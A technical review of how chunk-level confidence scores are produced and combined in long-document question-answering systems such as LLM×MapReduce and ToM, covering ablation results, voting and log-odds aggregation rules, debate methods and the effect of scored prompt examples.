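In chapter 18 of *Great Expectations*, Pip says that "Miss Havisham was going to make my fortune on a grand scale". A model given only this chapter and following the Jerry examples could reasonably give "Miss Havisham" a 5. That score ties with the 5 for "Magwitch" from chapter 39, even though the model scored both chunks properly.

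The same thing happens with a contract that sets a notice period of 30 days in one clause and changes it to 60 in a later amendment. Each chunk fully supports its own answer, so both should score 5. To choose correctly, the reducer needs the extracted information to include the fact that the amendment replaces the earlier clause. A higher score for either answer would be a poor substitute for that fact.

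Scoring answers by how well the text supports them can even favour the wrong answer. In a detective story, a suspect may say plainly that he spent the night in Paris, while a train ticket in another chapter implies that he was in London. If he is lying, the false answer has more explicit support than the true one, which has to be inferred. A model could avoid this by treating his statement as unreliable, but the chunk that contains it may give no reason to do so.

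The map prompt includes a reminder that the model has only part of the document and an instruction to consider how complete its information is. The model might therefore lower its score because another chunk could change the answer. However, it can't identify which chunks have this problem, and the Jerry examples don't show how much to deduct. The single score then has to reflect both how strongly the chunk supports an answer and how much might be missing.

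### What happened when Zhou and colleagues removed the calibration step

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens on average. They used nine tasks:

- three that require finding a planted key, number or value
- four on English texts, covering summaries, open questions, multiple-choice questions and the identification of a masked speaker
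- one that requires finding a bug in a program
- one that requires finding particular numbers in a long list.

The models and baselines are now dated. Llama3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in April 2024, averaged 68.66 with LLM×MapReduce. GPT-4 averaged 57.34, and Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, averaged 51.62. Zhou and colleagues calculated the GPT-4 and Claude 2 scores by rescoring outputs that InfiniteBench's developers had already published.

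Running the same model with and without the method is a much better test of it than comparing different models. With the method, the average score of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model from June 2024, rose from 54.74 to 65.97. About 70% of that gain came from a single retrieval task, on which its score rose from 29.00 to 98.80, while its maths score fell from 59.71 to 54.29. These results reflect the combined effects of chunking, the structured notes and the confidence scores.

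Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation on the Llama3 system, removing components to measure their effect. They first removed in-context confidence calibration, then the structured notes as well.

| Llama3-70B-Instruct system | Retrieval | English understanding | Code debugging | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LLM×MapReduce | 99.56 | 41.23 | 62.94 | 91.43 |
| Without calibration | 96.00 | 39.18 | 58.12 | 90.00 |
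| Without calibration or structured notes | 97.14 | 25.93 | 46.45 | 56.00 |

Removing calibration lowered every score by 1.4 to 4.8 points. Zhou and colleagues write that English understanding suffered most, but their table shows larger drops in code debugging and retrieval.

Outside retrieval, the structured notes made a much bigger difference than calibration. Once calibration was gone, removing the notes as well lowered performance by a further 13.3 points in English understanding, 11.7 in code debugging and 34.0 in maths. Those drops were 87%, 71% and 96% of the total falls on those tasks. This fits the contract example, where the reducer can resolve the conflict if it has the right facts, whatever the confidence scores are. The percentages depend partly on the order of removal, since there is no result for a system with calibrated scores but without the other fields.

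The losses from removing calibration are small enough that they could be due to chance. They amount to 19 of InfiniteBench's 394 code-debugging questions and five of its 350 maths questions. The code loss is about 1.4 times the difference that chance would typically produce between two independent runs of that size. A question-by-question comparison could give a firmer result, but Zhou and colleagues published only the totals and reported no repeat runs.

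The English understanding average combines tasks scored in different ways. For example, two people checked the masked-speaker answers by hand because the automatic score tended to reward longer responses. A two-point fall in this average therefore can't be converted into a number of questions, and the ablation table doesn't show which of the four tasks it came from.

Retrieval followed a different pattern, scoring 97.14 with both components removed but 96.00 with only calibration removed. The structured notes seemed to make retrieval slightly worse when calibration was missing. This may be because the model still wrote scores but had no common standard for them, so the reducer gave too much weight to wrong answers from some chunks.

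That explanation depends on what the ablation removed, which Zhou and colleagues do not specify. They define the score as one of the four structured fields, and in-context confidence calibration as the principles and examples that make the scores consistent. By that definition, every note in the table's second row still has a score, and the loss measures the value of the calibration alone. If they removed the score field too, the loss measures the combined value of the score and its calibration.

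The ablation also measures only the final answers. Zhou and colleagues did not report an expected calibration error, an AUROC or any other comparison between scores and correctness. They did not count how many questions produced conflicting answers, or how often the reducer resolved those conflicts correctly. The results are therefore consistent with better conflict resolution but don't demonstrate it.

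The scoring step could also help by changing the chunk answers themselves. Examples that penalise unsupported claims might make the model more careful when it writes each answer, or more likely to return "[NO INFORMATION]". The final answer could then improve even if the reducer ignored every score. One test would be to save the chunk notes and run the reducer on them twice, once with the original scores and once with the scores shuffled between notes. Any difference would have to come from how the reducer used the scores.

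Zhou and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, on notes and answers that Llama3-70B-Instruct produced for about 4,900 documents. Used within LLM×MapReduce, the small model averaged 31.86 on the four English tasks, compared with 28.20 for GPT-4. Its training notes included the larger model's confidence scores, which nobody had compared with the correct answers, so it learned to imitate those scores whether or not they were reliable.

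### Filtering notes without a graded score

*SEGMENT+* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month as the first version of LLM×MapReduce, does not use graded confidence. For each chunk, the model writes a note with one field for evidence quoted from the text and another for reasoning. In response to a second prompt, it labels each note "keep" or "remove", depending on whether the note contains anything useful for the question. Further calls merge the remaining notes if necessary, and the final call receives only these notes.

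In their example, the question is who kills a film character called Mr. White. One note contains a passage in which Eddie shoots at Mr. White, along with reasoning that the text doesn't establish his death. Another contains evidence that the police killed him. The filter keeps both notes and removes a third that has no relevant information. The model then correctly answers "the police". It doesn't need a confidence score to choose between Eddie and the police because the first note already includes the reason the evidence against Eddie is weak.

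Shi and colleagues tested versions without the filter, without the structured notes and without either, using ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Both components helped on average across five sets of questions about long documents. The filter mattered more for Vicuna-7B, an early small model that may have been easier to distract with irrelevant notes. But a filter of this kind doesn't resolve conflicts itself, because it keeps both notes when two relevant ones disagree and doesn't mark either as more reliable.

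### Do later systems test the score?

At least one later system reuses the four fields. *ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, November 2025) organises a document as a tree. A small model first divides each chunk into headings and subheadings. The system then groups related sections and summarises them to form higher levels. The main model answers the question from the lowest sections, merges the answers of neighbouring sections, and repeats this at each level up to the top.

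Every step produces a new score, this time out of 10. The prompts again use Jerry, but with three examples instead of six. The claim that he can swim scores 10, the claim that he will be an athlete scores 7, and the claim that he likes chess scores 0. These scores are in the same proportions as those in LLM×MapReduce.

Guo and colleagues tested one version that kept the tree but not what they call the in-context confidence measure, and another that kept the measure but not the tree's higher levels. The results are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, except for the multiple-choice questions, where they are the percentage answered correctly.

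| Question set | Full ToM | Without confidence | Without higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | 59.3 | 51.4 | 53.0 |
| MuSiQue | 47.3 | 39.3 | 42.5 |
| InfiniteBench, open questions | 38.6 | 31.7 | 36.6 |
| InfiniteBench, multiple choice | 85.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 |

Removing confidence lowered the results by 4.6 to 8.0 points. On four of the five sets, this hurt more than removing the higher levels of the tree, the system's main new feature. This ablation is stronger evidence for the score than the one in LLM×MapReduce, because the losses are larger and the rest of the system stayed in place.

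One reason for a larger effect could be that ToM merges answers repeatedly. A bad choice at a low level can carry through to the top, so the score has more opportunities to help. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also has no version that keeps the scores but removes the Jerry examples, so it can't show whether the examples make the scores more useful.

At least one comparison in the table may also mix two models, which makes the size of that loss uncertain. The caption says the tests used DeepSeek-V3, an open model, but in the paper's main results, four of the five figures for the full system are GPT-4o's. Only the 38.6 is DeepSeek-V3's, and GPT-4o scored 41.2 on that set. The two InfiniteBench sets had only 100 questions each, so the seven-point fall in multiple choice represents seven questions.

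Guo and colleagues' worked example suggests that the model doesn't always use the scale as the Jerry examples intend. The question is who stole a diamond necklace from a museum. The first section describes the robbery without naming a suspect, and the model answers that the thief is unknown, with a score of 6. The second lists three suspects, and the model answers that there is insufficient evidence, with a score of 7. The third contains fingerprints and other evidence against a man called Alex Turner, and the model names him with a score of 9.

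The first two scores seem to express confidence that the section doesn't identify the thief, which is reasonable but different from confidence in an answer. LLM×MapReduce would discard a note marked "[NO INFORMATION]", but ToM's prompts have no such rule. If the evidence against Turner had been weaker and scored 6, "insufficient evidence" would have had the highest score. A reducer that reads the notes can recognise this as a non-answer, but a program that just picks the highest score would return it.

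The scores also rise as the answers move up the tree. Merging the first two sections gives a tentative answer of Turner with a score of 6. The model then reconsiders that result alongside a summary of the same sections and raises the score to 7, although it has no new evidence. The final score is 10, higher than that of any individual section, so it may not mean the same thing as a 10 given to a single section.

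Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, published in March 2026, include a score in the design but don't test it. Their system assigns a separate agent to each document and combines the agents' reports. They define the output of agent $i$ as a pair:

$$o_i = \langle s_i, r_i \rangle, \qquad r_i \in [0,1]$$

Here $s_i$ is the written report and $r_i$ is a relevance or confidence score. However, the published prompt for the agents calls only for findings, each marked as found or not found. Scores are also absent from the prompt for combining the reports and from the published algorithm for that step.

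SPD-RAG scored 58.1 out of 100 on 102 questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers. A single call with all the documents scored 68.0 but cost more than twice as much. No experiment removes $r_i$, so we can't tell from these results whether it helped. The final prompt also instructs the model to keep a repeated fact only once. This saves space but can hide how many documents support an answer, which would be useful to know if the documents disagreed.

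Versions 2 and 3 of LLM×MapReduce did not keep the chunk score. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, April 2025) adapted the approach to writing survey articles from large collections of papers. It still uses structured notes, which now contain a summary of each paper and suggested changes to the article's outline. A model scores each revised outline out of ten for how informative it is, and the program uses these scores to select revisions. If the only two candidates score 8 and 6, it samples the first with a probability of 8/14, or 57%.

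This gives the scores a precise role that they lacked in the first version, but they now measure how informative an outline is, and an informative outline doesn't guarantee that every statement in the article is true. Wang and colleagues also used the same kind of score to decide how many rounds of revision worked best, so that analysis can't show whether the score is a good guide to quality.

*LLM×MapReduce-V3* (Chao, Lin and colleagues, October 2025) divides survey writing among several agents and lets the user intervene. It also summarises each source and suggests changes to the outline, including where the two conflict. It has no confidence score for individual sources. Both versions may have dropped the score because the task changed. When two papers disagree, a survey can report both positions, whereas a system that answers a question usually has to choose one.

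## Which rule should turn chunk scores into one answer?

In LLM×MapReduce, a model weighs the chunk scores when it writes the final answer. A program can instead combine the scores by a fixed rule, which makes the result repeatable and shows how much each score counted. The usual rules can choose different answers from the same scores, because each is based on a different assumption about what the scores mean.

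### What each rule needs from the scores

Suppose chunk $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ with confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1. The simplest rule returns the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{a} = a_k, \qquad k = \arg\max_i \, p_i$$

In LangChain's map-rerank chain, which is older than LLM×MapReduce, the model answers from each document separately and scores each answer from 0 to 100. The program then returns the answer with the highest score. The default prompt includes three scored examples. In one, a witness without his glasses can't tell whether a car was a sports car or an SUV, and an answer that names both gets 60.

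Choosing the answer with the highest score requires only that the scores rank answers correctly across chunks. If the model inflates every score by the same amount, the result doesn't change, and marks out of five work as well as probabilities. But if a wrong answer gets the highest score, the rule picks it, however many other chunks agree on the right one.

Clark and Gardner used the highest-score rule with their paragraph-reading systems, whose raw scores had no common scale. On documents assembled from Wikipedia articles, the standard system got worse once it read more than two paragraphs. Their most effective remedy, shared normalization, changed the training. The usual method turns the raw score $s_{ap}$ of candidate $a$ in paragraph $p$ into a probability by dividing by a total for that paragraph. Clark and Gardner divided by a total over every candidate $b$ in every paragraph $q$ of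 the set $D$ that they sampled from the same document:

$$\Pr(a, p) = \frac{\exp(s_{ap})}{\sum_{q \in D}\,\sum_{b \in q}\exp(s_{bq})}$$

Adding a constant to every score in one paragraph now changes the probabilities, so training penalises the model for scoring a whole paragraph too high. The model still reads each paragraph alone. Trained this way, and with some paragraphs that contained no answer, the system reached its best F1 score of 72.4 when given 15 paragraphs. When it received only the correct paragraph, its F1 was about half a point lower than without this training.

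A system that relies on prompts can't use this remedy, because the benefit comes from training the model that produces the scores. Dividing the stated scores by their total afterwards doesn't change their order, so the highest-score rule would still choose the same answer.

The second rule adds up the scores for each answer. *Compare to Correct* (2026) gives a general form, in which $h_i$ is 1 for an answer the program keeps and 0 for one it filters out:

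$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i h_i \, p_i \, \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Adding up the scores for each answer gives a majority vote if every score is the same and nothing is filtered out. Otherwise the size of the scores matters, and three weak guesses that agree at 0.3 each outweigh one different answer at 0.85. On the five-point scale in LLM×MapReduce, an answer that the model infers from two chunks and scores 3 each time would outweigh a different answer that one chunk states outright and the model scores 5. The program also has to treat "Magwitch" and "Abel Magwitch" as the same answer, or it will split their votes.

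The third rule converts each score to log-odds before adding. For two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_{i:\,a_i=A}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{i:\,a_i=B}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule if the scores are accurate probabilities and the chunks are independent, meaning that for a given right answer, an error in one chunk doesn't make errors in the others more or less likely. A score of 0.5 adds nothing, and a lower score counts against the answer. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.84. Models often state confidences between 90% and 100%, so the rule is most sensitive where their scores are least informative. A score of 1 has infinite weight, so in practice a program has to cap the scores below 1.

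The alternative to all three is a reducer that reads the notes. It doesn't need the scores to follow a particular scale, and it can use facts that the formulas leave out. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes a similar argument about combining verdicts from several models. Because voting rules use only the models' decisions and confidence scores, the paper proposes a "fuser" model that also reads their written critiques.

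### An example in which the rules disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely at the start, and the chunks are independent. The model answers A with 0.85 confidence from one chunk and B with 0.6 confidence from each of two others.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.85 | 0.60 | A |
| Sum of scores | 0.85 | 1.20 | B |
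| Sum of log-odds | 1.73 | 0.81 | A, with probability 0.72 |
| Sum of log-odds, if A's chunk is right only 65% of the time | 0.62 | 0.81 | B, with probability 0.55 |

If the stated scores are accurate, the correct probability for A is 0.72, and summing the scores picked the less likely answer. The sum ignores the probability each chunk leaves for the other answer. With only two possible answers, a chunk that gives B 0.6 also gives A 0.4. Including those amounts raises A's total to 1.65 and B's to 1.35, so A wins.

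If A's chunk is right only 65% of the time, B becomes the better choice. The better choice changes from A to B at 69%, so an overstatement of 16 percentage points is enough to make the log-odds rule choose wrongly. The highest-score rule would choose A even with the corrected figure, because it only compares 0.65 with 0.6 and ignores the second vote for B.

The number of possible answers also matters. With only two, any two chunks that are both wrong must agree. With four, they could easily choose different wrong answers, so agreement is stronger evidence that they are right. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the formula for a source that is right with probability $r$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other $K-1$ answers. Its report should shift the log-odds of its answer against any other by

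$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log(K-1)$$

With four possible answers, every vote gains $\log 3$, or about 1.10. In the example, A's total becomes 2.83 and B's becomes 3.01. B is now the most likely answer, with probability 0.52 against 0.43 for A, although the chunk scores have not changed.

That bonus for agreement depends on errors being spread evenly across the wrong answers. In *Great Expectations*, almost every wrong answer about Pip's benefactor will be Miss Havisham, because Pip believes it is her, so ten chunks that produce her name are hardly better evidence than one.

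### What happens when chunks make the same mistake?

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) states the independence assumption for combining the answers of several models. Chunks of one document are likely to violate it, because a false claim can appear in several chapters and overlapping chunks can contain the same sentence. The same model also usually reads every chunk, so if it misinterprets the question once, it will probably do so again. It may also have learned something about the answer in training, which would affect every chunk's score, and adding the log-odds would count that information once per chunk.

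In the two-answer example, suppose the second chunk that gives B only repeats a passage from the first. The two chunks then provide only as much evidence as one, so A's probability is 0.79 instead of 0.72. If A's chunk is right only 65% of the time, counting the repeated passage twice changes the answer from A to B. B has a probability of 0.55 if we treat the chunks as independent, but A has a probability of 0.55 if we count the passage once.

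Repeated answers from one model can be far from independent. If a model gave 50 independent answers to a question with two options, and each was right 55% of the time, a 40 to 10 majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1 nano's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority was wrong half the time. Answers from separate chunks should be closer to independent because the chunks contain different text, but they still come from the same model.

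A program can remove some of the duplication before it counts votes. *VecCISC* (2026) groups similar reasoning for the same answer and has a critic model score only representatives of each group. A chunked system could group notes that quote the same passage, though this would not remove errors that come from the model itself.

The reducer may share those errors. Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, giving the model in each trial a proposed answer from a tool, a document or another source. The models were more easily persuaded by answers they already considered likely. Source errors that resembled a model's own typical mistakes lowered its accuracy more than random errors at the same rate. This is a reason to use a different model as the reducer, since the model that wrote a mistaken chunk answer is also likely to find it convincing.

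### How well does confidence-weighted voting work?

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested weighted votes on nine open models and four sets of reasoning questions. Each model answered a question several times and scored its own answers, and the program converted the scores $c_i$ into weights that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{c}_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(c_j/T)}, \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]\,\tilde{c}_i$$

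The temperature $T$ controls how much the scores matter. When it is very high, every answer has nearly the same weight and the result is a majority vote. When it is close to zero, the answer with the highest score wins. In the example with one vote for A at 0.85 and two for B at 0.6, A wins if $T$ is below 0.36 and B wins if it is above. The best value depends on the scores, so Taubenfeld and colleagues chose it using questions with known answers.

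They compared the weighted vote with a majority vote by counting how many answers the majority vote needed to match its accuracy.

| Confidence score | ECE after rescaling | Right answer scored above wrong one, same question | Answers a majority vote needed to match ten weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
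| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for choosing an answer. Within-question discrimination, which is how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question, predicted how well a score chose answers. Even P(True) ranked only 62% of these pairs correctly. With ten answers per question, P(True) improved accuracy by a relative 1.1%, and stated confidence from 0 to 100 improved it by 0.4%.

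A small experiment with stated confidence found a larger gain. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. A majority vote got 73.1% right. Weighting the answers by three verbal levels of confidence raised this to 75.3%, and choosing the answer with the highest total of 0-to-10 confidence scores raised it to 78.3%. The majority vote used answers from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt could explain part of the gain. A stricter test would count the same 16 answers with and without their scores.

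Both experiments used repeated answers to one prompt, which all rest on the same information, so a majority vote is a sensible starting point. In a chunked system, the right answer may appear in one chunk out of thirty, and the other chunks should return nothing. If several of them return guesses instead, they can outvote the right answer, while the highest-score rule could still select it. *AgentFugue* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which teams of agents search for information separately. By default, it returns the answer with the highest self-reported confidence, and it treats the weighted vote as a compromise between that rule and a majority vote.

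### Does a reducer use the scores it reads?

A reducer that reads "0.85" beside one answer and "0.6" beside another may ignore the numbers or give them too much weight. Early results were discouraging. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's" to trivia questions before GPT-3 completed the answer. With that phrase, GPT-3 answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase contained a figure between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. Zhou et al. suggested that the model was imitating online writing, where "100%" often appears in phrases like "not 100% sure".

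*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) attached credibility labels to documents in the prompt, which is closer to what a reducer reads. The labels had little effect on ChatGPT, so the researchers built about 15,000 training examples to teach models to use them.

Later models did respond to a stated accuracy, but not in proportion to it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence from its token probabilities, then told it that another model had chosen the other latitude and how often that model was right. In one condition, they hid Gemma's original answer when it chose again. Gemma changed its answer more often when the other model's stated accuracy was higher.

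An ideal reasoner would keep its answer whenever its own confidence was higher than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma needed to be much more confident than that:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On two-way choices, Gemma usually followed an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, unless its own confidence was above 0.77. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed moved it 1.1 times as much. When Gemma could see its original answer, it changed that answer in 39% of cases with opposing advice, compared with 85% when it couldn't. A reducer might therefore give too much weight to a note that contradicts the answer it is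 leaning towards, or too readily keep an answer it has already written down.

Kawada and Kellis tested in separate trials whether a model could recognise a wrong answer and whether it would adopt that answer when another source supplied it. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. A step in which the reducer checks each chunk answer may therefore have little effect on its final choice.

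It also matters how much evidence a number represents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the original evidence was worth to it. The right answer is 64 in both cases, but the full sequence was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the counts were worth 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

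A chunk note is also a summary, so a reducer may give the evidence behind it far too much or too little weight. Li and colleagues found that having the model write out the counts before answering largely solved the problem. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. But when a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. A reducer could similarly list each distinct answer with its scores and supporting passages before choosing, which would also let a user check for mistakes. None of these experiments tested a reducer with scored notes from different chunks.

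The scores may not help much even if a reducer uses them. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before gpt-oss-20b rewrote its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The result rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Several rules applied to the same system

The most direct comparison of rules comes from a 2026 shared task, in which several teams ran their systems on the same questions. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answered 64 scored questions about films from a collection of about two million passages. A model attempted each question three or four times. Before each new attempt, the system removed the passages that earlier attempts had retrieved, so the attempts read different text, much as chunk calls do.

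A program calculated most of the confidence scores in this system, rather than the model stating them. The model recorded claims with quotations, and the program checked whether each quotation appeared in its passage and supported the claim. The program based these scores on the checked claims and their overlap with the wording of the answer. The model could submit an answer more than once during an attempt, and the program rejected submissions with too little evidence.

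Knafou and colleagues combined the attempts in four ways:

- Most confident: return the submission with the highest score.
- Summed agreement: add the scores of all submissions that give the same answer, up to a maximum of 100.
- Model as judge: show the model every submission with its score and evidence, and have it write a final answer with its own stated confidence.
- Independent agreement: give each attempt one vote, or 0.35 of a vote if it had adopted an earlier attempt's answer. Evidence strength breaks ties. The final confidence is 100 if at least two attempts reached the chosen answer independently, 50 if at least two attempts proposed answers but no two reached the same one independently, and 0 if only one attempt proposed anything.

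The task measured confidence with the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR). It combines $R_U$, the average confidence in right answers, with $R_O$, which is one minus the average confidence in wrong answers:

$$\text{HMR} = \frac{2 R_U R_O}{R_U + R_O}$$

| Rule | Right answers, out of 64 | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 58 | 0.810 | 0.837 | 0.2719 |
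| Most confident | 59 | 0.848 | 0.654 | 0.4915 |
| Summed agreement | 57 | 0.990 | 0.753 | 0.3956 |
| Model as judge | 60 | 0.943 | 0.825 | 0.2952 |
| Independent agreement | 60 | 0.792 | 0.375 | 0.6985 |

The rules hardly differed in accuracy. The first three rows each have 56 correct answers, and only three questions separate the best row from the worst. Confidence differed much more. Summing the scores pushed them towards the maximum for both right and wrong answers. The judge model tied for the most right answers, but its stated confidence still averaged 0.825 when it was wrong, even though it had been given all the evidence and all the calculated scores.

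Independent agreement looks best, but Knafou and colleagues designed it after studying the system's errors on these same 64 questions, and they point out that it still needs testing on new ones. Its HMR also depends heavily on its four wrong answers. If one of them had received a confidence of 100 instead of 50, the HMR would have been 0.61. The organisers never scored this run or the judge run, so Knafou and colleagues matched most answers to ones the organisers had already marked. They labelled the remaining few by hand.

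HMR also gives a perfect score of 1 to a system that gets every question wrong with zero confidence, so Knafou and colleagues suggest multiplying HMR by accuracy. The product is 0.65 for independent agreement, 0.45 for most confident and 0.28 for the judge.

Adding up scores can count the same evidence twice. In one case, two attempts reached different answers, each with a score of 100. The attempt with the wrong answer had already submitted it once with a score of 77.1, but the program rejected that submission because it had too little evidence. Summed agreement included both submissions, so the wrong answer beat the right one by 177.1 to 100. Counting each attempt once would have produced a tie, and comparing the strength of the supporting evidence would then have picked the right answer. A chunked system could make the same mistake if it retried a failed call and kept both results, or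 if two overlapping chunks returned the same passage.

Incomplete answers could also get high scores. For a question about what food is associated with Hannibal Lecter, the most-confident rule returned "fava beans" with a score of 100. The expected answer was "Liver with Chianti", and the system's evidence contained the full quotation, which mentions liver, fava beans and Chianti. The program had verified that the evidence was real, but not that the answer included the right part of it.

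Counting questions caused a different failure. Fifteen of the 64 questions asked for a number or an age, and the attempts disagreed on four of them, for example with 5 against 8 and 8 against 18. Each attempt counted the items it found. The evidence was all true, but it didn't show whether the list was complete. In each of the four cases, one attempt had the right number, but the system chose another. In two cases, the system rejected the right answer for being too long. In the other two, an attempt with the right answer failed the evidence check and lost to one that passed with too low a count.

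Better confidence scores might have led to correct answers on those four questions, but only because one attempt had found every item. When a document is split into chunks, often no chunk contains the full list. The map calls then have to return the items themselves, because a voting rule can only pick a number that one of the calls has already returned.

### Should the chunks debate instead?

Model calls that read different chunks can also respond to each other before the system settles on an answer. In LongAgent (2024), a leader model divides a long text among several member models and compares their answers. If two members disagree, they share their chunks, and one of them answers again using both. MADAM-RAG (2025) assigns one agent to each retrieved document. An aggregator summarises the agents' answers, and the agents read the summary and may revise their answers over several rounds.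 The system can return more than one answer if the question is ambiguous.

Neither system needs a confidence score to start with, and LongAgent's exchange gives a member information that a score can't convey. If the chunk from chapter 18 of *Great Expectations* supports Miss Havisham and the chunk from chapter 39 supports Magwitch, a model that reads both can see that the later chapter corrects Pip's mistake. But the two chunks have to fit in the window together, and every exchange adds calls. With many conflicting chunks, comparing every pair would quickly require too many calls.

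Debate is less useful when the participants only exchange opinions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had five copies of the same model debate the same question for five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, debate got 84.7% right on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90.8% for a majority vote on the first answers. They cite a theoretical reason for this. If the agents are identical and give every opinion equal weight, the expected probability $p_t$ that an agent assigns to the right answer doesn't change from one round to the next:

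$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{earlier rounds}] = p_{t-1}$$

Weighting the opinions by confidence raises this probability on average, provided that more confident answers are more often right. The agents also have to use each other's scores, and Zhu and colleagues warn that they may not. They therefore trained the models both to state calibrated confidence and to use the scores they read. For comparison, they trained another version to combine answers without a reward for good confidence scores. Starting from equally diverse answers, the version trained on confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show whether untrained models would benefit from the scores.

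Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, left the models unchanged but corrected their stated confidence scores using questions with known answers. In debates between GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showing the corrected scores raised final accuracy from 78.3% to 83.1%. When the two models still disagreed after debating, the system took the more confident answer if it had scores and chose at random if it didn't. But each model's own final answers also improved, from 76.7% to 83.1% for Llama and from 79.8% to 81.0% for GPT-4o mini. The rule for settling disagreements can't explain those gains, so the scores probably helped during the debate as well.

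In both of these experiments, every agent saw the same question and had no private evidence. Discussion can help more when agents read different chunks, because one may have a passage that the others haven't seen. But sharing only answers and scores is also riskier in that case, since an agent with the crucial passage could adopt the answer of several confident agents that lack it. Quoting the evidence with each answer would reduce that risk but lengthen the prompt in every round.

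## Do scored examples in the prompt make confidence more accurate?

Scored examples could improve confidence scores in three ways. They could fix the meaning of the scale, so that a 3 stands for the same strength of evidence in every chunk. They could shift the average confidence, which would help a model that is usually overconfident. Or they could improve the ranking, so that right answers score above wrong ones more often.

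Zhou and colleagues designed the Jerry examples in LLM×MapReduce to fix the scale. Suppose that, without examples, the model gives 4 out of 5 both to an answer that one chunk states outright and to an answer that it only infers from another. With examples in which stated claims score 5 and inferred ones score 3, the two answers get different scores. Suppose also that stated answers are right 80% of the time and inferred ones 40%. As probabilities, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.6, so both would be 0.2 too high. The reducer would still have a good reason to choose the answer marked 5, provided that those rates hold in every chunk:

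$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score } s, \text{chunk } i) = h(s) \quad \text{for every chunk } i$$

Scores are comparable across chunks if the same function $h$ applies to every chunk. Choosing the answer with the highest score also requires $h$ to increase with $s$. Calibration is much stricter because it requires $h(s) = s$. The examples can make scores comparable across chunks without making them calibrated.

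Raising or lowering every chunk's confidence by the same amount doesn't change the order of the chunks, so a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after adding examples is not evidence that the reducer will choose better answers.

### Does the model copy the numbers it sees?

An example also gives the model a number to copy. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the voting test on GPT-4.1 nano, studied this copying with three small open models and three classification tasks. The prompt for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, contained two worked questions, each with an answer and a confidence out of 10. The prompt didn't explain why one answer deserved a 5 and the next a 6, so the examples showed the format without giving a standard for scoring. Any effect of changing the numbers therefore had to come from the numbers themselves.

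When both examples had the same score, the model's own scores clustered. When one example had a very high score, the model mostly gave scores between 8 and 10. Pairs of close but different scores worked best. The researchers chose 5 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for another, balancing task accuracy against the correlation between stated confidence and the probability the model assigned to its answer. They did not compare confidence with correctness in this search, so it shows that example scores affect the model's scores, but not which example scores make them most accurate.

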